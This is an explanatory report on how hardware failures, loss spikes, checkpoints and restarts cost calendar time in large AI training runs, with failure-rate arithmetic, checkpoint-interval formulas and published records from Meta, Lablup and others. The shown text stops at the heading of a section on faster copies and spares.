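# Loss spikes, hardware failures and restarts in large AI training runs, and the calendar time they cost

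## What a large training run is and how its calendar time is lost

A training run is the long computation that turns an untrained neural network into a working AI model. The network starts with random weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that determine how it responds to an input. The run adjusts these weights little by little until the network predicts its training data well. For a language model, those data are trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a single chip could process in a human lifetime. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's Llama 3, which was trained on 16,384 GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip). That run lasted around two months, according to *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* by Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch AI finds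 that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects the growth to stop near nine months, which runs would reach around 2027 on the current trend, because longer runs make little economic sense.

Few runs of this size finish without a break. A chip fails, a program hangs, or the training loss (the prediction error that training tries to reduce) suddenly jumps and engineers decide to return to an earlier point in the run. An interruption is any event that stops a run from making useful steps, and each one delays the finishing date.

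The date a training run ends matters more if AI systems come to do most AI research. A laboratory could then have thousands of very fast researchers all waiting for one run to finish. This wait is a serial delay, meaning calendar time that must pass before the next step can begin and that adding workers does not shorten.

### One training step

A run is a series of training steps, each of which updates the weights once using one batch of data. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* divides a step on a single chip into three phases. In the forward pass, the model makes its predictions for the batch. The backward pass computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Finally, the optimizer moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Adam, a widely used optimizer, also keeps two running averages for every weight, and a run cannot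 properly resume without them.

With thousands of chips the same step goes like this:

1. The software splits the batch. Recent runs use roughly 4 to 60 million tokens per batch. If 1,000 copies of the model share a batch of 16 million tokens, each copy gets 16,000.
2. Each copy runs its forward and backward pass on its own share and arrives at its own gradient.
3. The copies average their gradients in an exchange called an all-reduce, after which every copy holds the same average. This is a collective operation: every chip of a group must take part before any can go on.
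4. Every copy applies the same update, so all of them hold identical weights again, and the next batch begins.

A large model does not fit on one chip, so each copy is split across many chips, which exchange partial results throughout each training step. *SPARe* (2026), a paper on fault-tolerant training, describes the layout as N groups of M GPUs, with one copy of the model per group. One failed machine typically stops its whole group.

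*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Meta, a normal step at about that scale takes about 20 seconds. A run at that pace completes 4,320 steps a day.

### Why one stopped chip stops them all

Most large runs are synchronous, meaning all the chips work on the same step at the same time, so all of them have to work. If one chip out of 16,000 fails halfway through a step, the gradient from its group never arrives. The other groups finish their shares within seconds, enter the all-reduce, which combines the gradients from every group, and wait there for the missing one.

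It is usually hard to drop a lost participant from a running job. The communication libraries typically fix the list of participants at the start, so any change to it means rebuilding the connections among all of them. The normal remedy is to stop the whole job and restart it from a saved state. Foreman (2026), in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a lecture from Argonne National Laboratory, concludes that the average time between job failures is therefore roughly the average time between failures of one machine, divided by the number of machines.

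Salpekar and colleagues built an exception, a system in which only the copy with the broken chip drops out while the others continue with a smaller batch. Once repaired, that copy fetches the current state from the working copies, contributes a gradient of zero for the step it missed, and is then level with the rest. This approach loses some throughput and makes the batch size vary from step to step. In tests on 256 GPUs, they found no significant effect on the quality of the final model, which is encouraging, but the system is meant for much larger runs.

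The idle chips cannot start on later steps while they wait, because the gradient for step 501 depends on the weights that step 500 produces. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) therefore treats the number of optimizer steps as an inherently serial dimension of training, along with the number of layers in the model.

A team can take fewer, larger steps. The number of steps is the amount of data divided by the batch size, as Epoch AI explains. By Hugging Face's figures, the first Llama was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million, or about 350,000 steps. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, trained on ten times as much data but needed only about 233,000 steps because its batches were about 60 million tokens.

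This works up to a point called the critical batch size. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of the gradient, and past some size there is little noise left to remove. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use an approximation from earlier work for the improvement in loss from one step:

$$\Delta L = \frac{\Delta L_{\text{max}}}{1 + b_{\text{noise}}/b}$$

Here $b$ is the batch size, $\Delta L_{\text{max}}$ is the improvement from an infinitely large batch, and $b_{\text{noise}}$ is the critical batch size. A batch of the critical size yields half the maximum improvement. A batch four times as large yields four fifths of it, so four times the work produces 1.6 times the progress. More chips can shorten a run, but with rapidly falling returns, and the steps must still run one after another.

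### Checkpoint, restart, rollback, fresh start

A crash wipes the chips' working memory, so teams regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and optimizer state from which the run can resume. Foreman also lists the step number, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data. For a model with 20 billion weights, the checkpoint was 232 gigabytes. Saving it in the simplest way delayed training by about 24 seconds, and loading it took about a minute.

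Take a small run that saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, at 20 seconds a step, and has reached step 370.

- A chip dies. The team resumes from the latest checkpoint, at step 300, and trains 70 steps again, which takes 23 minutes. This is a restart.
- The loss jumps, and the engineers trace the trouble to about step 290. The checkpoint from step 300 already contains the damage, so they resume from step 200 and discard 170 steps, or 57 minutes of work. This is a rollback.
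- The engineers find that the run has had a flaw from the beginning, say a bug in the way the program reads its data. No checkpoint helps. They abandon the run and begin at step zero, and all 370 steps (a little over two hours) are gone. This is a fresh start.

In a toy run, the three differ by minutes. Forty days into a real run with the same checkpoint spacing, a restart still repeats 50 steps on average, or about 17 minutes of training. A fresh start discards all forty days, as much training as about 3,500 restarts would.

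(Usage varies. Lu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Training Overhead Ratio*, call even the return to the latest checkpoint a roll-back, and at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, the word can mean going back to older program code.)

### Six parts of the lost time

Retraining accounts for only part of the time lost to an interruption. The chipmaker NVIDIA computes downtime as the time spent saving checkpoints, plus the number of errors multiplied by the time it takes to detect and recover from each one. Recovery time includes lost work, shutdown and restart. The formula has no separate term for human intervention, although NVIDIA remarks that recovery often takes hours longer when an engineer has to step in. A better debugger would save that kind of time, so it is useful to divide downtime more finely.

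| Part | Kind of time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the fault | Thinking | Wan and colleagues: about a minute after a clear error, 30 or 60 minutes for a hang that only a timeout catches |
| Waiting for a person | Thinking | NVIDIA: often part of the hours that manual intervention adds |
| Diagnosing | Thinking, mostly | Wan and colleagues: 2 to 15 minutes for clear errors, more than 8 hours for one case of silently wrong arithmetic |
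| Replacing or repairing hardware | Repair | Salpekar and colleagues: up to 5 minutes to obtain machines again, far less with spares standing by |
| Reloading | Machine | Salpekar and colleagues: about 200 seconds just to reconnect 98,000 GPUs |
| Retraining discarded steps | Machine | About 15 minutes on average if checkpoints are 30 minutes apart |

Time spent waiting for a person counts as thinking time, even though it involves no thought, because an automatic debugger that is always on duty would remove it. Such a debugger would not shorten reloading, since a correct diagnosis does not make a checkpoint load faster.

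The categories in the table overlap more than they appear to. *L4* (2025), a study of failures in large training jobs, describes diagnosis as slow and labour-intensive, which suggests that faster reasoning could save a lot of time. But ByteDance spent the eight hours on stress tests, running suspect machines until the fault recurred. The fault was intermittent, so even a perfect reasoner would have had to wait for some of that evidence. Slow detection also adds machine time later, because the longer bad weights go undetected, the more checkpoints they spoil and the further back the rollback has to go.

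Foreman's lecture describes a case in which people's response time added almost nothing to the delay. One evening in May 2026, a job on Argonne's Aurora supercomputer stopped producing output after step 37, with no error message. A watchdog program, set to act after 30 minutes without output, killed the job, swapped out one machine on a guess, and launched a second attempt four seconds later. Nearly all of the delay before the relaunch was spent detecting the failure, and the watchdog's timeout setting determined how long that took.

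Some interruptions are deliberate. Of the incidents that Wan and colleagues counted over three months, 17% were stops to change code or data. These took no time to detect or diagnose, so the only time lost was in getting back to training.

### From effective training time to days

The usual summary of all this is the effective training time ratio, or ETTR: the share of calendar time that a run spends on steps that are kept. If a run needs a certain amount of useful training time, then

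$$\text{calendar time} = \frac{\text{useful time}}{\text{ETTR}}$$

A run that needs 60 days of productive training takes 66.7 calendar days on a decent system, with an ETTR of 90%. On a very good system, with an ETTR of 97%, it takes 61.9 days, just under five days less. Wan and colleagues report an ETTR of 97% for a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs.

The six parts enter the ratio in two places. In a simplified version of the formula that Lu and colleagues derive, with checkpoint saving left out,

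$$\text{ETTR} = \frac{\text{MTBF} - \text{discarded training}}{\text{MTBF} + \text{stopped time}}$$

where MTBF, the mean time between failures, is the average running time from one failure to the next, and stopped time is everything from the fault to the first step after reloading. Take three hours between failures, close to what Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* estimates for 16,384 GPUs, with 15 minutes of discarded training and 15 minutes stopped. The ETTR is then 165/195, or 85%, and sixty useful days take 71. A debugger that cut the stopped time to 5 minutes would bring that down to about 67 days, and the retraining would remain.

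Published figures for the productive share of a run differ in what they count. Salpekar and colleagues put this share at 44% for fully synchronous training on 100,000 GPUs, which would stretch sixty days of training to 136. They reason that a failure comes every 18 minutes and recovery takes 10 of those, leaving 8 for training. If the 18 minutes were all running time, as in the formula above, the same recovery time would give a share of 18/28, or 64%, and the run would take 93 days. Their breakdown of the 10 minutes also lists no time for retraining lost steps, which would lower either percentage. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) does count replayed steps as lost, because it treats only time spent on new data as effective.

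An ETTR based only on stoppages also leaves out time lost to slow running. A straggler, a machine that still works but lags, slows every machine that waits for it, but the run keeps making steps, so this ETTR does not change. Lu and colleagues account for the slowdown by weighting each moment by the run's speed relative to normal, so ten days at 80% speed count as eight. The division above gives the right date only if useful time means time at normal speed.

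### Lost days and wasted chip-hours

Reports of training failures often give the damage in chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran or stood idle. Chip-hours measure cost, and a failure can waste many of them without causing any delay. For example, a three-day side experiment on 1,000 chips that turns out to be worthless because of a bug wastes 72,000 chip-hours. If nobody was waiting for the result and the main run was on other chips, the main run still finishes on the same day. Stopping a main run on 16,384 chips for an hour wastes less than a quarter as many chip-hours, but it delays everything that depends on the run by an hour.

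Teams deliberately leave some machines unused to save calendar time. ByteDance keeps spare machines idle so that a replacement is ready when one fails. When the cause of a hang is hard to locate, its system removes a whole group of machines (eight in a job on 9,600 GPUs) so that the run can resume sooner, even though typically only one or two are at fault.

Lost time counts as serial delay when later work has to wait for the affected job. If the team had needed that side experiment to choose the learning rate for the main run, the same bug would have delayed the main run by three days.

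## How often hardware stops a run as clusters grow

The mean time between failures (MTBF) gets shorter as a cluster grows. A single GPU can run for years without trouble, but Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs, any of which could halt the job, and the run stopped about every three hours.

### Why MTBF falls as one over the number of chips

Suppose that each chip fails at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ failures an hour, whatever happens to the others. The chance that one chip gets through $t$ hours is then $e^{-\lambda t}$. A synchronous job gets through only if all $N$ chips do, and since they fail independently, the chances multiply:

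$$P(\text{no failure in } t \text{ hours}) = \left(e^{-\lambda t}\right)^N = e^{-N\lambda t}$$

This is the formula for a single chip with $N$ times the failure rate. The average wait for one chip is $1/\lambda$, so for the job

$$\text{MTBF}_{\text{job}} = \frac{1}{N\lambda} = \frac{\text{MTBF}_{\text{chip}}}{N}$$

Epoch AI uses a rate of one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours for the H100, the NVIDIA GPU in Meta's cluster. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs have a failure every 30 minutes, and a million have one every 3 minutes. The figure is a failure rate, not a lifespan. No H100 has been in service for 50,000 hours (nearly six years), but a thousand of them running for 50 hours add up to the same number of GPU-hours.

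Failures are unevenly spaced, which an average doesn't show. With 1,024 such chips, the MTBF is 49 hours, and about six days in ten pass without a failure. With 16,384, the MTBF is three hours, and only about one day in 2,600 passes without a failure. More than a quarter of the gaps between failures at that size are shorter than an hour, so a run can easily fail again soon after it has recovered.

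### The Llama 3 record

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the most detailed published count of interruptions in a single large run. It covers 54 days of training the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion weights, on 16,384 GPUs. Of the 466 interruptions, 47 were planned, either for automated maintenance such as firmware upgrades or for operators to change the configuration or data. The other 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours.

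| Cause of unexpected interruption | Count | Share of 419 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs, including their memory | 268 | 64% |
| Software bugs and dependencies | 56 | 13% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned maintenance of machines | 32 | 8% |
| Other parts of the machines (network cards, disks, power supplies and so on) | 21 | 5% |
| Communication timeouts of unknown cause | 7 | 2% |

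Meta's summary attributes 58.7% of the interruptions to GPU problems, which looks like a mistake. Its table lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the total, but 148 is 35.3% of the 419 interruptions. The counts add up to 419, while the percentages add up to only about 95%, so the counts are safer to use. Within the GPU group, 72 interruptions came from the high-bandwidth memory mounted next to the processor, and only 6 from silent data corruption, a wrong result that raises no error. The ordinary processors (CPUs) in the same machines caused two interruptions in 54 days.

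Meta reports that only three of the 466 interruptions required significant manual intervention, an average of one every 18 days, and that automation handled the rest. The ETTR stayed above 90%, so less than 5.4 of the 54 days were lost. If interruptions caused all of that loss, each took less than 17 minutes on average.

Multiplying 16,384 GPUs by 54 days gives 21.2 million GPU-hours, or about 50,700 for each unexpected interruption. Epoch AI's figure of 50,000 hours comes from the same calculation, according to its notes. It counts interruptions from software bugs, cables and maintenance as well as from GPU faults. GPU faults alone occurred once per 79,000 GPU-hours. That is close to the estimate in *FFTrainer* (2025), a paper on fast recovery, which puts the mean time between failures of most commodity GPUs at 80,000 to 100,000 hours.

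Later papers repeat the 30-minute figure for 100,000 GPUs, but those that cite Epoch AI for it add no new evidence, because the figure is based on Meta's 54 days of data.

### Meta's research clusters and the ratio that is not 16

Meta has also studied two research clusters, in which many teams share about 24,000 A100 GPUs, the generation before the H100. The study gives 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 GPUs and 1.8 hours for jobs on 16,384. The two figures differ by a factor of only 4.4, which seems at first to contradict the 1/N rule. Under that rule, sixteen times as many GPUs should cut 7.9 hours to about 30 minutes.

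Meta measured the 7.9 hours between failures for 1,024-GPU jobs but projected the 1.8 hours for 16,384-GPU jobs. For the projection, it took a failure rate pooled over jobs of many sizes and assumed that the time between failures shrinks in proportion to the number of GPUs (the 1/N rule). The same pooled rate would give a 1,024-GPU job 28.8 hours between failures, so the real jobs of that size failed more than three times as often as the rate implies. The 4.4-fold gap between 7.9 and 1.8 hours neither supports nor contradicts the 1/N rule, because it compares one group of jobs with a rate drawn from a wider set.

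It is less clear why the 1,024-GPU jobs did so badly. Chance could explain part of it, since a shared cluster runs relatively few jobs that large. A faulty machine that crashes the same job after several restarts would also add to the failure count each time. The Llama 3 run on 16,384 GPUs averaged 3.1 hours between unexpected interruptions, considerably longer than projected, but it used newer chips in a dedicated training cluster.

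### Published counts on one scale

Dividing GPU-hours by the number of interruptions gives a rough way to compare clusters of different sizes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a technical report from the cluster-software company Lablup, covers 504 B200 GPUs (the generation after the H100) that a group of Korean companies used to train a language model. It records 17 failures in 55 days, or one per 39,000 GPU-hours.

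Salpekar and colleagues report a larger and more recent record from Meta, for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. The job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. With eight GPUs in each server, that is one interruption per 83,000 GPU-hours.

| Record | GPU-hours per interruption | Gap this would mean at 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, job on about 32,000 GPUs | 83,000 | 50 minutes |
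| Llama 3, 16,384 GPUs | 50,700 | 30 minutes |
| Lablup, 504 GPUs | 39,000 | 23 minutes |
| Meta's research clusters, projected for 16,384 GPUs | 29,500 | 18 minutes |
| Meta's research clusters, measured at 1,024 GPUs | 8,100 | 5 minutes |

Lablup's B200s appear to fail more often than Llama 3's H100s, but the two counts cover different things. Llama 3's covers stops of a single job, whatever the cause, while Lablup's covers failures anywhere in the cluster, including its three spare machines. Five of Lablup's 17 events are in a residual category that includes degraded performance, which need not stop a job. But Lablup leaves out application errors, network cards and optical cables, some of which did stop the Llama 3 job. Counting only GPU faults brings the rates closer, at one per 79,000 GPU-hours for Llama 3 and one per 67,000 for Lablup's cluster.

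Seventeen failures are also too few to pin down the rate. If failures arrive at random, the true rate could be anywhere between one per 24,000 GPU-hours and one per 67,000. That range includes the Llama 3 figure, so these data do not show that B200s fail more often.

"Failure" is a looser word here than it sounds. The GPU driver identified ten of Lablup's 17 events, and for all ten NVIDIA's prescribed remedy was to restart the program, reset the chip or reboot the machine. (ByteDance's incident counts have no place in the table, because Wan and colleagues pool all the company's language-model jobs and give no GPU-hours to divide by.)

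The two Meta training records are the most alike, and the improvement from the first to the second is probably real. Faulty GPU processors caused 35% of the unexpected stops in the Llama 3 run but 7% in the later job. Salpekar and colleagues credit fixes for specific failure modes and a policy of quickly isolating GPUs that malfunction. Memory faults became the leading cause in the later job, at 23%. Faults in devices on the PCIe bus, which connects the parts of a server, rose from a negligible share to 18%.

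The number of interruptions alone is a poor guide to how many days a run loses. The later job stopped about nine times a day, slightly more often than Llama 3, but had an ETTR of 95 to 97%. Even if interruptions caused all of the lost time, each took only five to eight minutes on average.

### What breaks the assumption of independence

A few machines can cause a large share of failures, whereas the derivation treats every chip as equally likely to fail. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a machine from a job. Some of those exclusions were precautions, so the figure overstates how concentrated the actual faults were. Salpekar and colleagues report a clearer example from a job on some 4,000 servers, where 37 interruptions from numerical errors and silent corruption were all traced to seven servers, a pattern that random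 faults would almost never produce.

Such machines affect large jobs most. If one server in 500 is bad, a job on 16 servers has about a 97% chance of avoiding them all, while a job on 2,048 servers will include about four on average. Bad machines also make failures cluster in time, because a job that restarts on the same faulty machine will probably fail again. But because failures are concentrated in these machines, removing a few can help. In one job on 4,000 servers, removing seven would have prevented more than 5% of the interruptions while barely reducing computing power.

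Chips in the same rack share power, cooling and switches, so they can all fail together. *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026) gives the figures Meta uses to plan a cluster of 1,024 racks with 72 GPUs each. Each rack has 36 trays of two GPUs. A tray fails once in 20,000 hours, and the whole rack fails once in 10,000 hours. Adding the rates gives a failure somewhere in the cluster every 31 minutes, or one per 38,000 GPU-hours.

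Only one in 19 of those failures hits a whole rack, but each one removes 72 GPUs instead of two, so rack failures account for two thirds of all the GPUs lost. Losing GPUs in groups reduces the number of interruptions, since 72 GPUs that fail together stop the run once. It also makes them harder to replace, because a couple of spare trays cannot stand in for a rack.

Estimates of how often network links stop a run can be far off when they assume a failure rate instead of using a measured one. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) cites a measured rate from Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between machines and their switches fail each month. For 100,000 links, that is one failure every 13 hours. Llama 3's 35 network interruptions, scaled up to 100,000 GPUs, give one every six hours. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, cites an estimate that link failures would stop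 a 100,000-GPU job within half an hour. The arithmetic is right for one link per GPU, but it assumes that links have a mean life of five years.

Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of failure. Borrill reproduces, without vouching for it, an industry projection that a link somewhere in the cluster will flap (drop out and come back) every 3 hours with 20,000 GPUs and every 12 minutes with 200,000. Hard failures are much rarer, and a flap doesn't necessarily stop the job.

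Some causes of interruptions hardly depend on the number of chips. Epoch AI mentions software bugs, as well as power outages, fires and storms that take out a whole site. If Llama 3's software interruptions had stayed at the same number per day while everything else grew with the cluster, the gap between interruptions at 100,000 GPUs would be only slightly longer, at 34 minutes instead of 30. A defect shared by every machine is more troublesome, because identical drives running identical firmware, for example, can't be treated as failing independently. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a firmware bug put a growing number of solid-state drives into read-only mode.

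The run itself strains the shared power supply. When all the GPUs stop or start together, as they do at every interruption, the site's power draw can change by tens of megawatts at once. Meta described this as an ongoing challenge while training Llama 3.

It is reasonable to assume a constant failure rate only after new hardware has been through a break-in period, during which manufacturing flaws and installation mistakes show up. Epoch AI chose the Llama 3 data partly because those chips had already been through this period.

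Microsoft Research's *SIGMA* (2025) describes training on a new type of AI accelerator, whose maker it does not name. In the early months, a system of more than 1,600 chips had 5.5 disruptions a day, or one per 7,000 chip-hours, about seven times the Llama 3 rate. Many jobs failed within 5 to 20 minutes of starting, often before any training had begun, which suggested that some machines were already faulty when the jobs were launched.

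The team began to test every machine before a job could use it. From March to July 2025, the longest time a large job ran without a failure rose from 24 hours to 80. The longest run overstates typical reliability, and *SIGMA* does not give a monthly average, but the improvement is clear. The immature software stack probably caused more failures than a new generation of an established chip would have. Early unreliability still matters for frontier training because laboratories tend to put their largest runs on their newest hardware.

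### Runs on 100,000 GPUs and more

There is little public evidence for runs on more than 32,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues assume a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, or one per 30,000 GPU-hours. That is nearly three times the rate in their own 32,000-GPU job, and they do not explain the increase. They call the figure an estimate from their studies in one passage and attribute it to production data in another.

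The paper's figure of 18 minutes between failures may come from Meta's research clusters. Scaling the projection of 1.8 hours at 16,384 GPUs to the 98,000 GPUs of the paper's largest test gives 18 minutes. If that is the source, the figure reflects older A100 machines and is no evidence that failures grow faster than the number of chips. If it comes from a log of a real run at that size, the 1/N rule, under which doubling the number of GPUs halves the time between failures, is too optimistic at that scale. Either way, the paper's effective training time ratio (ETTR) of 44% depends on the 18-minute figure. With 50 minutes between failures and the same recovery time, the paper's method would give 80%.

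At least one finished model has now been trained on a cluster larger than this. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, in what the company called its largest run yet. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that the chips were NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell, in racks of 72, and mentions plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online. OpenAI appears to have published no failure log for the run.

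At one failure per 30,000 to 83,000 GPU-hours, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop every 18 to 50 minutes, or 29 to 80 times a day. Meta's planning figure for racks of the same size is within that range, at 23 minutes. On 400,000 GPUs, a run would stop every 4 to 13 minutes. OpenAI may have done better or worse, and it may have used a system in which a failed chip does not stop the whole job.

The expected number of hardware failures depends on total GPU-hours, so using more GPUs for a fixed amount of training concentrates the same number of failures into fewer days. If each of Llama 3's 419 unexpected stops had halted training for ten minutes, the 54-day run would have included 51.1 days of training and 2.9 days of downtime. On 100,000 GPUs, with the same efficiency and stop length, training time would fall to 8.4 days, but downtime would still be 2.9 days. The run would take 11.3 days in total,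 so 6.1 times as many GPUs would make it 4.8 times faster.

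## From a failure to the next useful step: checkpoints and restarts

The ten-minute stop in that example consists of a series of tasks that must all finish before training can continue. Better software and spare machines shorten some of these tasks, while others take longer as the cluster grows.

### The stages of a recovery

Salpekar and colleagues timed restarts at Meta on up to 98,000 GPUs, though they could not afford to repeat the largest tests, so the figures are rough. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adds times from a real pretraining run, in which a job on 6,144 GPUs recovered 103 times in about three weeks. A recovery goes like this:

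1. The system detects the failure. A crash usually leaves an error message, but a hang may show up only when a timer runs out. In NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, the default is ten minutes, according to *FFTrainer*. Meta's fault-tolerant system waits 60 seconds.
2. The scheduler removes the faulty machine and assigns a replacement. Meta's five-minute waits occur when the job gives back all its GPUs and requests a new set. In the Beam run, detection, shutdown and rescheduling together typically took 5.5 minutes.
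3. The chips reconnect and form their communication groups again. Meta's 200 seconds for this on 98,000 GPUs compare with 17 seconds on 16,000.
4. Each chip loads its part of the checkpoint. In the Beam run, everything from starting the program to being ready to train typically took 4.2 minutes.
5. The run takes its first step, which at Meta can last several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the program has to compile code and queue up training data.
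6. The run repeats the steps it had taken since the checkpoint.

The median time from a failure to the first resumed step was 9.7 minutes in the Beam run. Meta needed up to 10 minutes on 98,000 GPUs, after a lot of work on every stage of recovery. Salpekar and colleagues doubt that recovery time can stay constant as clusters grow.

A resumed run may also be slow at first. After a typical restart, Beam took 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its normal speed and 50 minutes to reach 95%. In 19 cases the job crashed again before it got there. Reflection AI estimates that a typical restart loses roughly an hour in total.

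The run's ETTR was 77% over 21.9 days, so about five days produced no lasting progress. The cluster was used for other purposes for 1.7 of those days. At the median length, the 103 restarts add up to only 17 hours, so most of the remaining loss must have come from retraining and a few much longer recoveries. Several power failures took down the whole fleet. The ETTR does not capture the slow periods after restarts. The GPUs averaged 18% of their theoretical peak over all steps, compared with 21% in steady running. Over 17 productive days, that difference amounts to roughly 2.4 days, more than three times the 17 hours estimated for restarts.

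### How often to save a checkpoint

A run that saves more often has less to retrain after a failure, but each save may delay training. John Young published a formula for the interval between saves that best balances the two in 1974, and John Daly refined it in 2006. Epoch AI later derived Young's result independently for AI training.

Suppose that each save stops training for a time $\delta$, that the run trains for a time $T$ between saves, and that the MTBF is $M$. After each failure the run stands still for a time $R$. As long as failures are fairly rare, the share of time lost is approximately

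$$L(T) = \frac{\delta}{T} + \frac{T}{2M} + \frac{R}{M}$$

The first term is the cost of saving. The second is retraining: a failure is equally likely at any point between two saves, so it discards $T/2$ on average. The third is the time the run stands still. To find the best interval, set the derivative with respect to $T$ to zero:

$$-\frac{\delta}{T^2} + \frac{1}{2M} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \sqrt{2\,\delta M}$$

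At this interval the run loses as much time to saving as to retraining, and the two together come to $\sqrt{2\delta/M}$.

If a save takes 30 seconds, failures are three hours apart and a restart takes ten minutes, the best interval between saves is $\sqrt{2 \times 30 \times 10{,}800}$ seconds, or about 13 minutes. Saving and redoing lost work then add about 7.5% to the training time and restarting adds 5.6%, so a run that needs 60 days of useful training takes about 68.

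| Interval between saves | Saving | Retraining | Restarting | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10.0% | 1.4% | 5.6% | 17% |
| 13 minutes | 3.7% | 3.7% | 5.6% | 13% |
| 30 minutes | 1.7% | 8.3% | 5.6% | 16% |
| 60 minutes | 0.8% | 16.7% | 5.6% | 23% |

The interval does not have to be exact, since even a 30-minute interval loses only about three percentage points more of the run's time than the optimum. No choice of interval changes the restart column, because $R/M$ does not contain $T$. Even if saving took no time and the run saved after every step, it would still lose ten minutes to restarting every three hours.

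Restarts also become the larger problem as clusters grow. With four times as many GPUs, the MTBF falls to 45 minutes. The time lost to saving and retraining doubles to 15%, while the time lost to restarting quadruples to 22%, assuming a restart still takes only ten minutes.

If failures came at regular intervals and each restart took as long as the gap between them, every restart would end just as the next failure struck, and progress would stop. Real failures are irregular, so some gaps are long enough for training. Suppose that failures also strike during restarts, each time forcing the restart to begin again. The run is then training at a given moment only if no failure has occurred in the previous $R$ minutes, which for random failures has probability

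$$\text{share of time spent training} = e^{-R/M}$$

before any loss to saving and retraining. When $R$ equals $M$, this is 37%. That point is important for another reason. The total work a cluster does is proportional to $N e^{-R/M}$, where $N$ is the number of GPUs, and since $M$ shrinks in proportion to $N$, this product is largest exactly when $R = M$. Beyond that size, adding GPUs makes the run finish later.

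### A complete record from 504 GPUs

*From Detection to Recovery*, Lablup's report on the Korean cluster of 504 B200 GPUs, gives enough detail to check the formula against practice. The main job ran on 60 of the 63 machines. It ended abnormally 23 times in 1,294 hours of training, or once every 56 hours. (These are stops of the job for any reason, including some that operators ordered, so the count differs from the cluster's 17 hardware failures.)

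Each stop discarded 0.98 hours of training on average, 22.6 hours in all. Checkpoints were 2.2 hours apart for most of the period, so the average is close to the half interval the formula predicts. When operators stopped the job themselves, they often did so a few minutes after a save, but unexpected failures could destroy two to three hours of work.

Each save held up training for an estimated 18 seconds, which makes the best interval between saves 45 minutes, a third of the interval in use. Lablup estimates that saving and repeating lost training took 2.2% of the time. Saving every 45 minutes would have reduced that to 1.3%, a difference of about 11 hours over the whole period.

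In 20 sessions where Lablup could time it, loading the checkpoint and training data took 33 minutes on average (median 31), longer than the Beam run's entire recovery. The storage system delivered only 22% of its maximum read bandwidth, and read requests spent more than half their time waiting in queues, so a faster network link probably wouldn't have helped much.

An earlier, far worse storage problem made the job take more than eight hours to start. Small reads from 60 machines at once overloaded the part of the storage system that tracks files. The problem had not appeared in tests on two to four machines. The teams found the cause by comparing measurements from the application, scheduler, network and storage on one timeline, and their fixes cut the start-up time to less than eight minutes.

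The downtime between training sessions was much longer than the reload. In 17 manual recoveries, the median downtime was 3.3 hours and the longest was 53 hours, because some failures happened at night or on a weekend. In four other recoveries, automatic retry relaunched the job about 11 minutes after each failure, and the median downtime was 1.9 hours.

This comparison makes automatic retry look better than it was. The 1.9 hours come only from retries that worked, and 8 of the 12 retry chains (repeated attempts to relaunch the same job) never got the job running again. Most of those 8 failed because of software or network faults that a restart could not fix, and one failed 30 times in a row. Lablup reports that the failed chains lost 35 GPU-hours, or 2.7% of total training time. But 2.7% of the 1,294-hour total is 35 hours of clock time, so the whole cluster probably lost about a day and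 a half.

Lablup also reports that 33% of the chains succeeded, compared with 12.5% of the sessions people started by hand (13 of 104). But a chain contains several attempts, and only 4 of the 61 retries led back to training. With 12 chains, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 65%, and the median, which comes from only four recoveries, is hardly more reliable. Three of the four successful chains needed only one retry, which suggests trying once or twice and then looking for the cause. Lablup proposes longer waits between attempts and a different response for each type of error.

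Some delays were unrelated to either method. After one hardware replacement, nobody had renewed the GPU licences, so the job could not assemble its 60 machines and retries failed for hours.

Lablup also looked for warning signs of failures. If a warning came early enough, the team could save a checkpoint and swap the machine before it failed, which would avoid most of the retraining, though not the restart. Lablup checked 751 measurements, such as temperatures, interrupts and network traffic, for the ten failures whose machine and time were known exactly. None gave a consistent signal across failure types, and the strongest signals differed even when the same machine failed twice in a similar way. In many cases the readings changed only at the moment of failure.

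One machine outside those ten did give some warning. Its memory repaired more and more faulty rows over 55 days before the GPU disappeared from the system. Ten failures are too few to rule out prediction, and Lablup is now testing models that combine many signals. But the study was retrospective, so it cannot show how many false alarms such models would raise, and a false alarm can stop a synchronous job unnecessarily.

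### Faster copies, spares and connections

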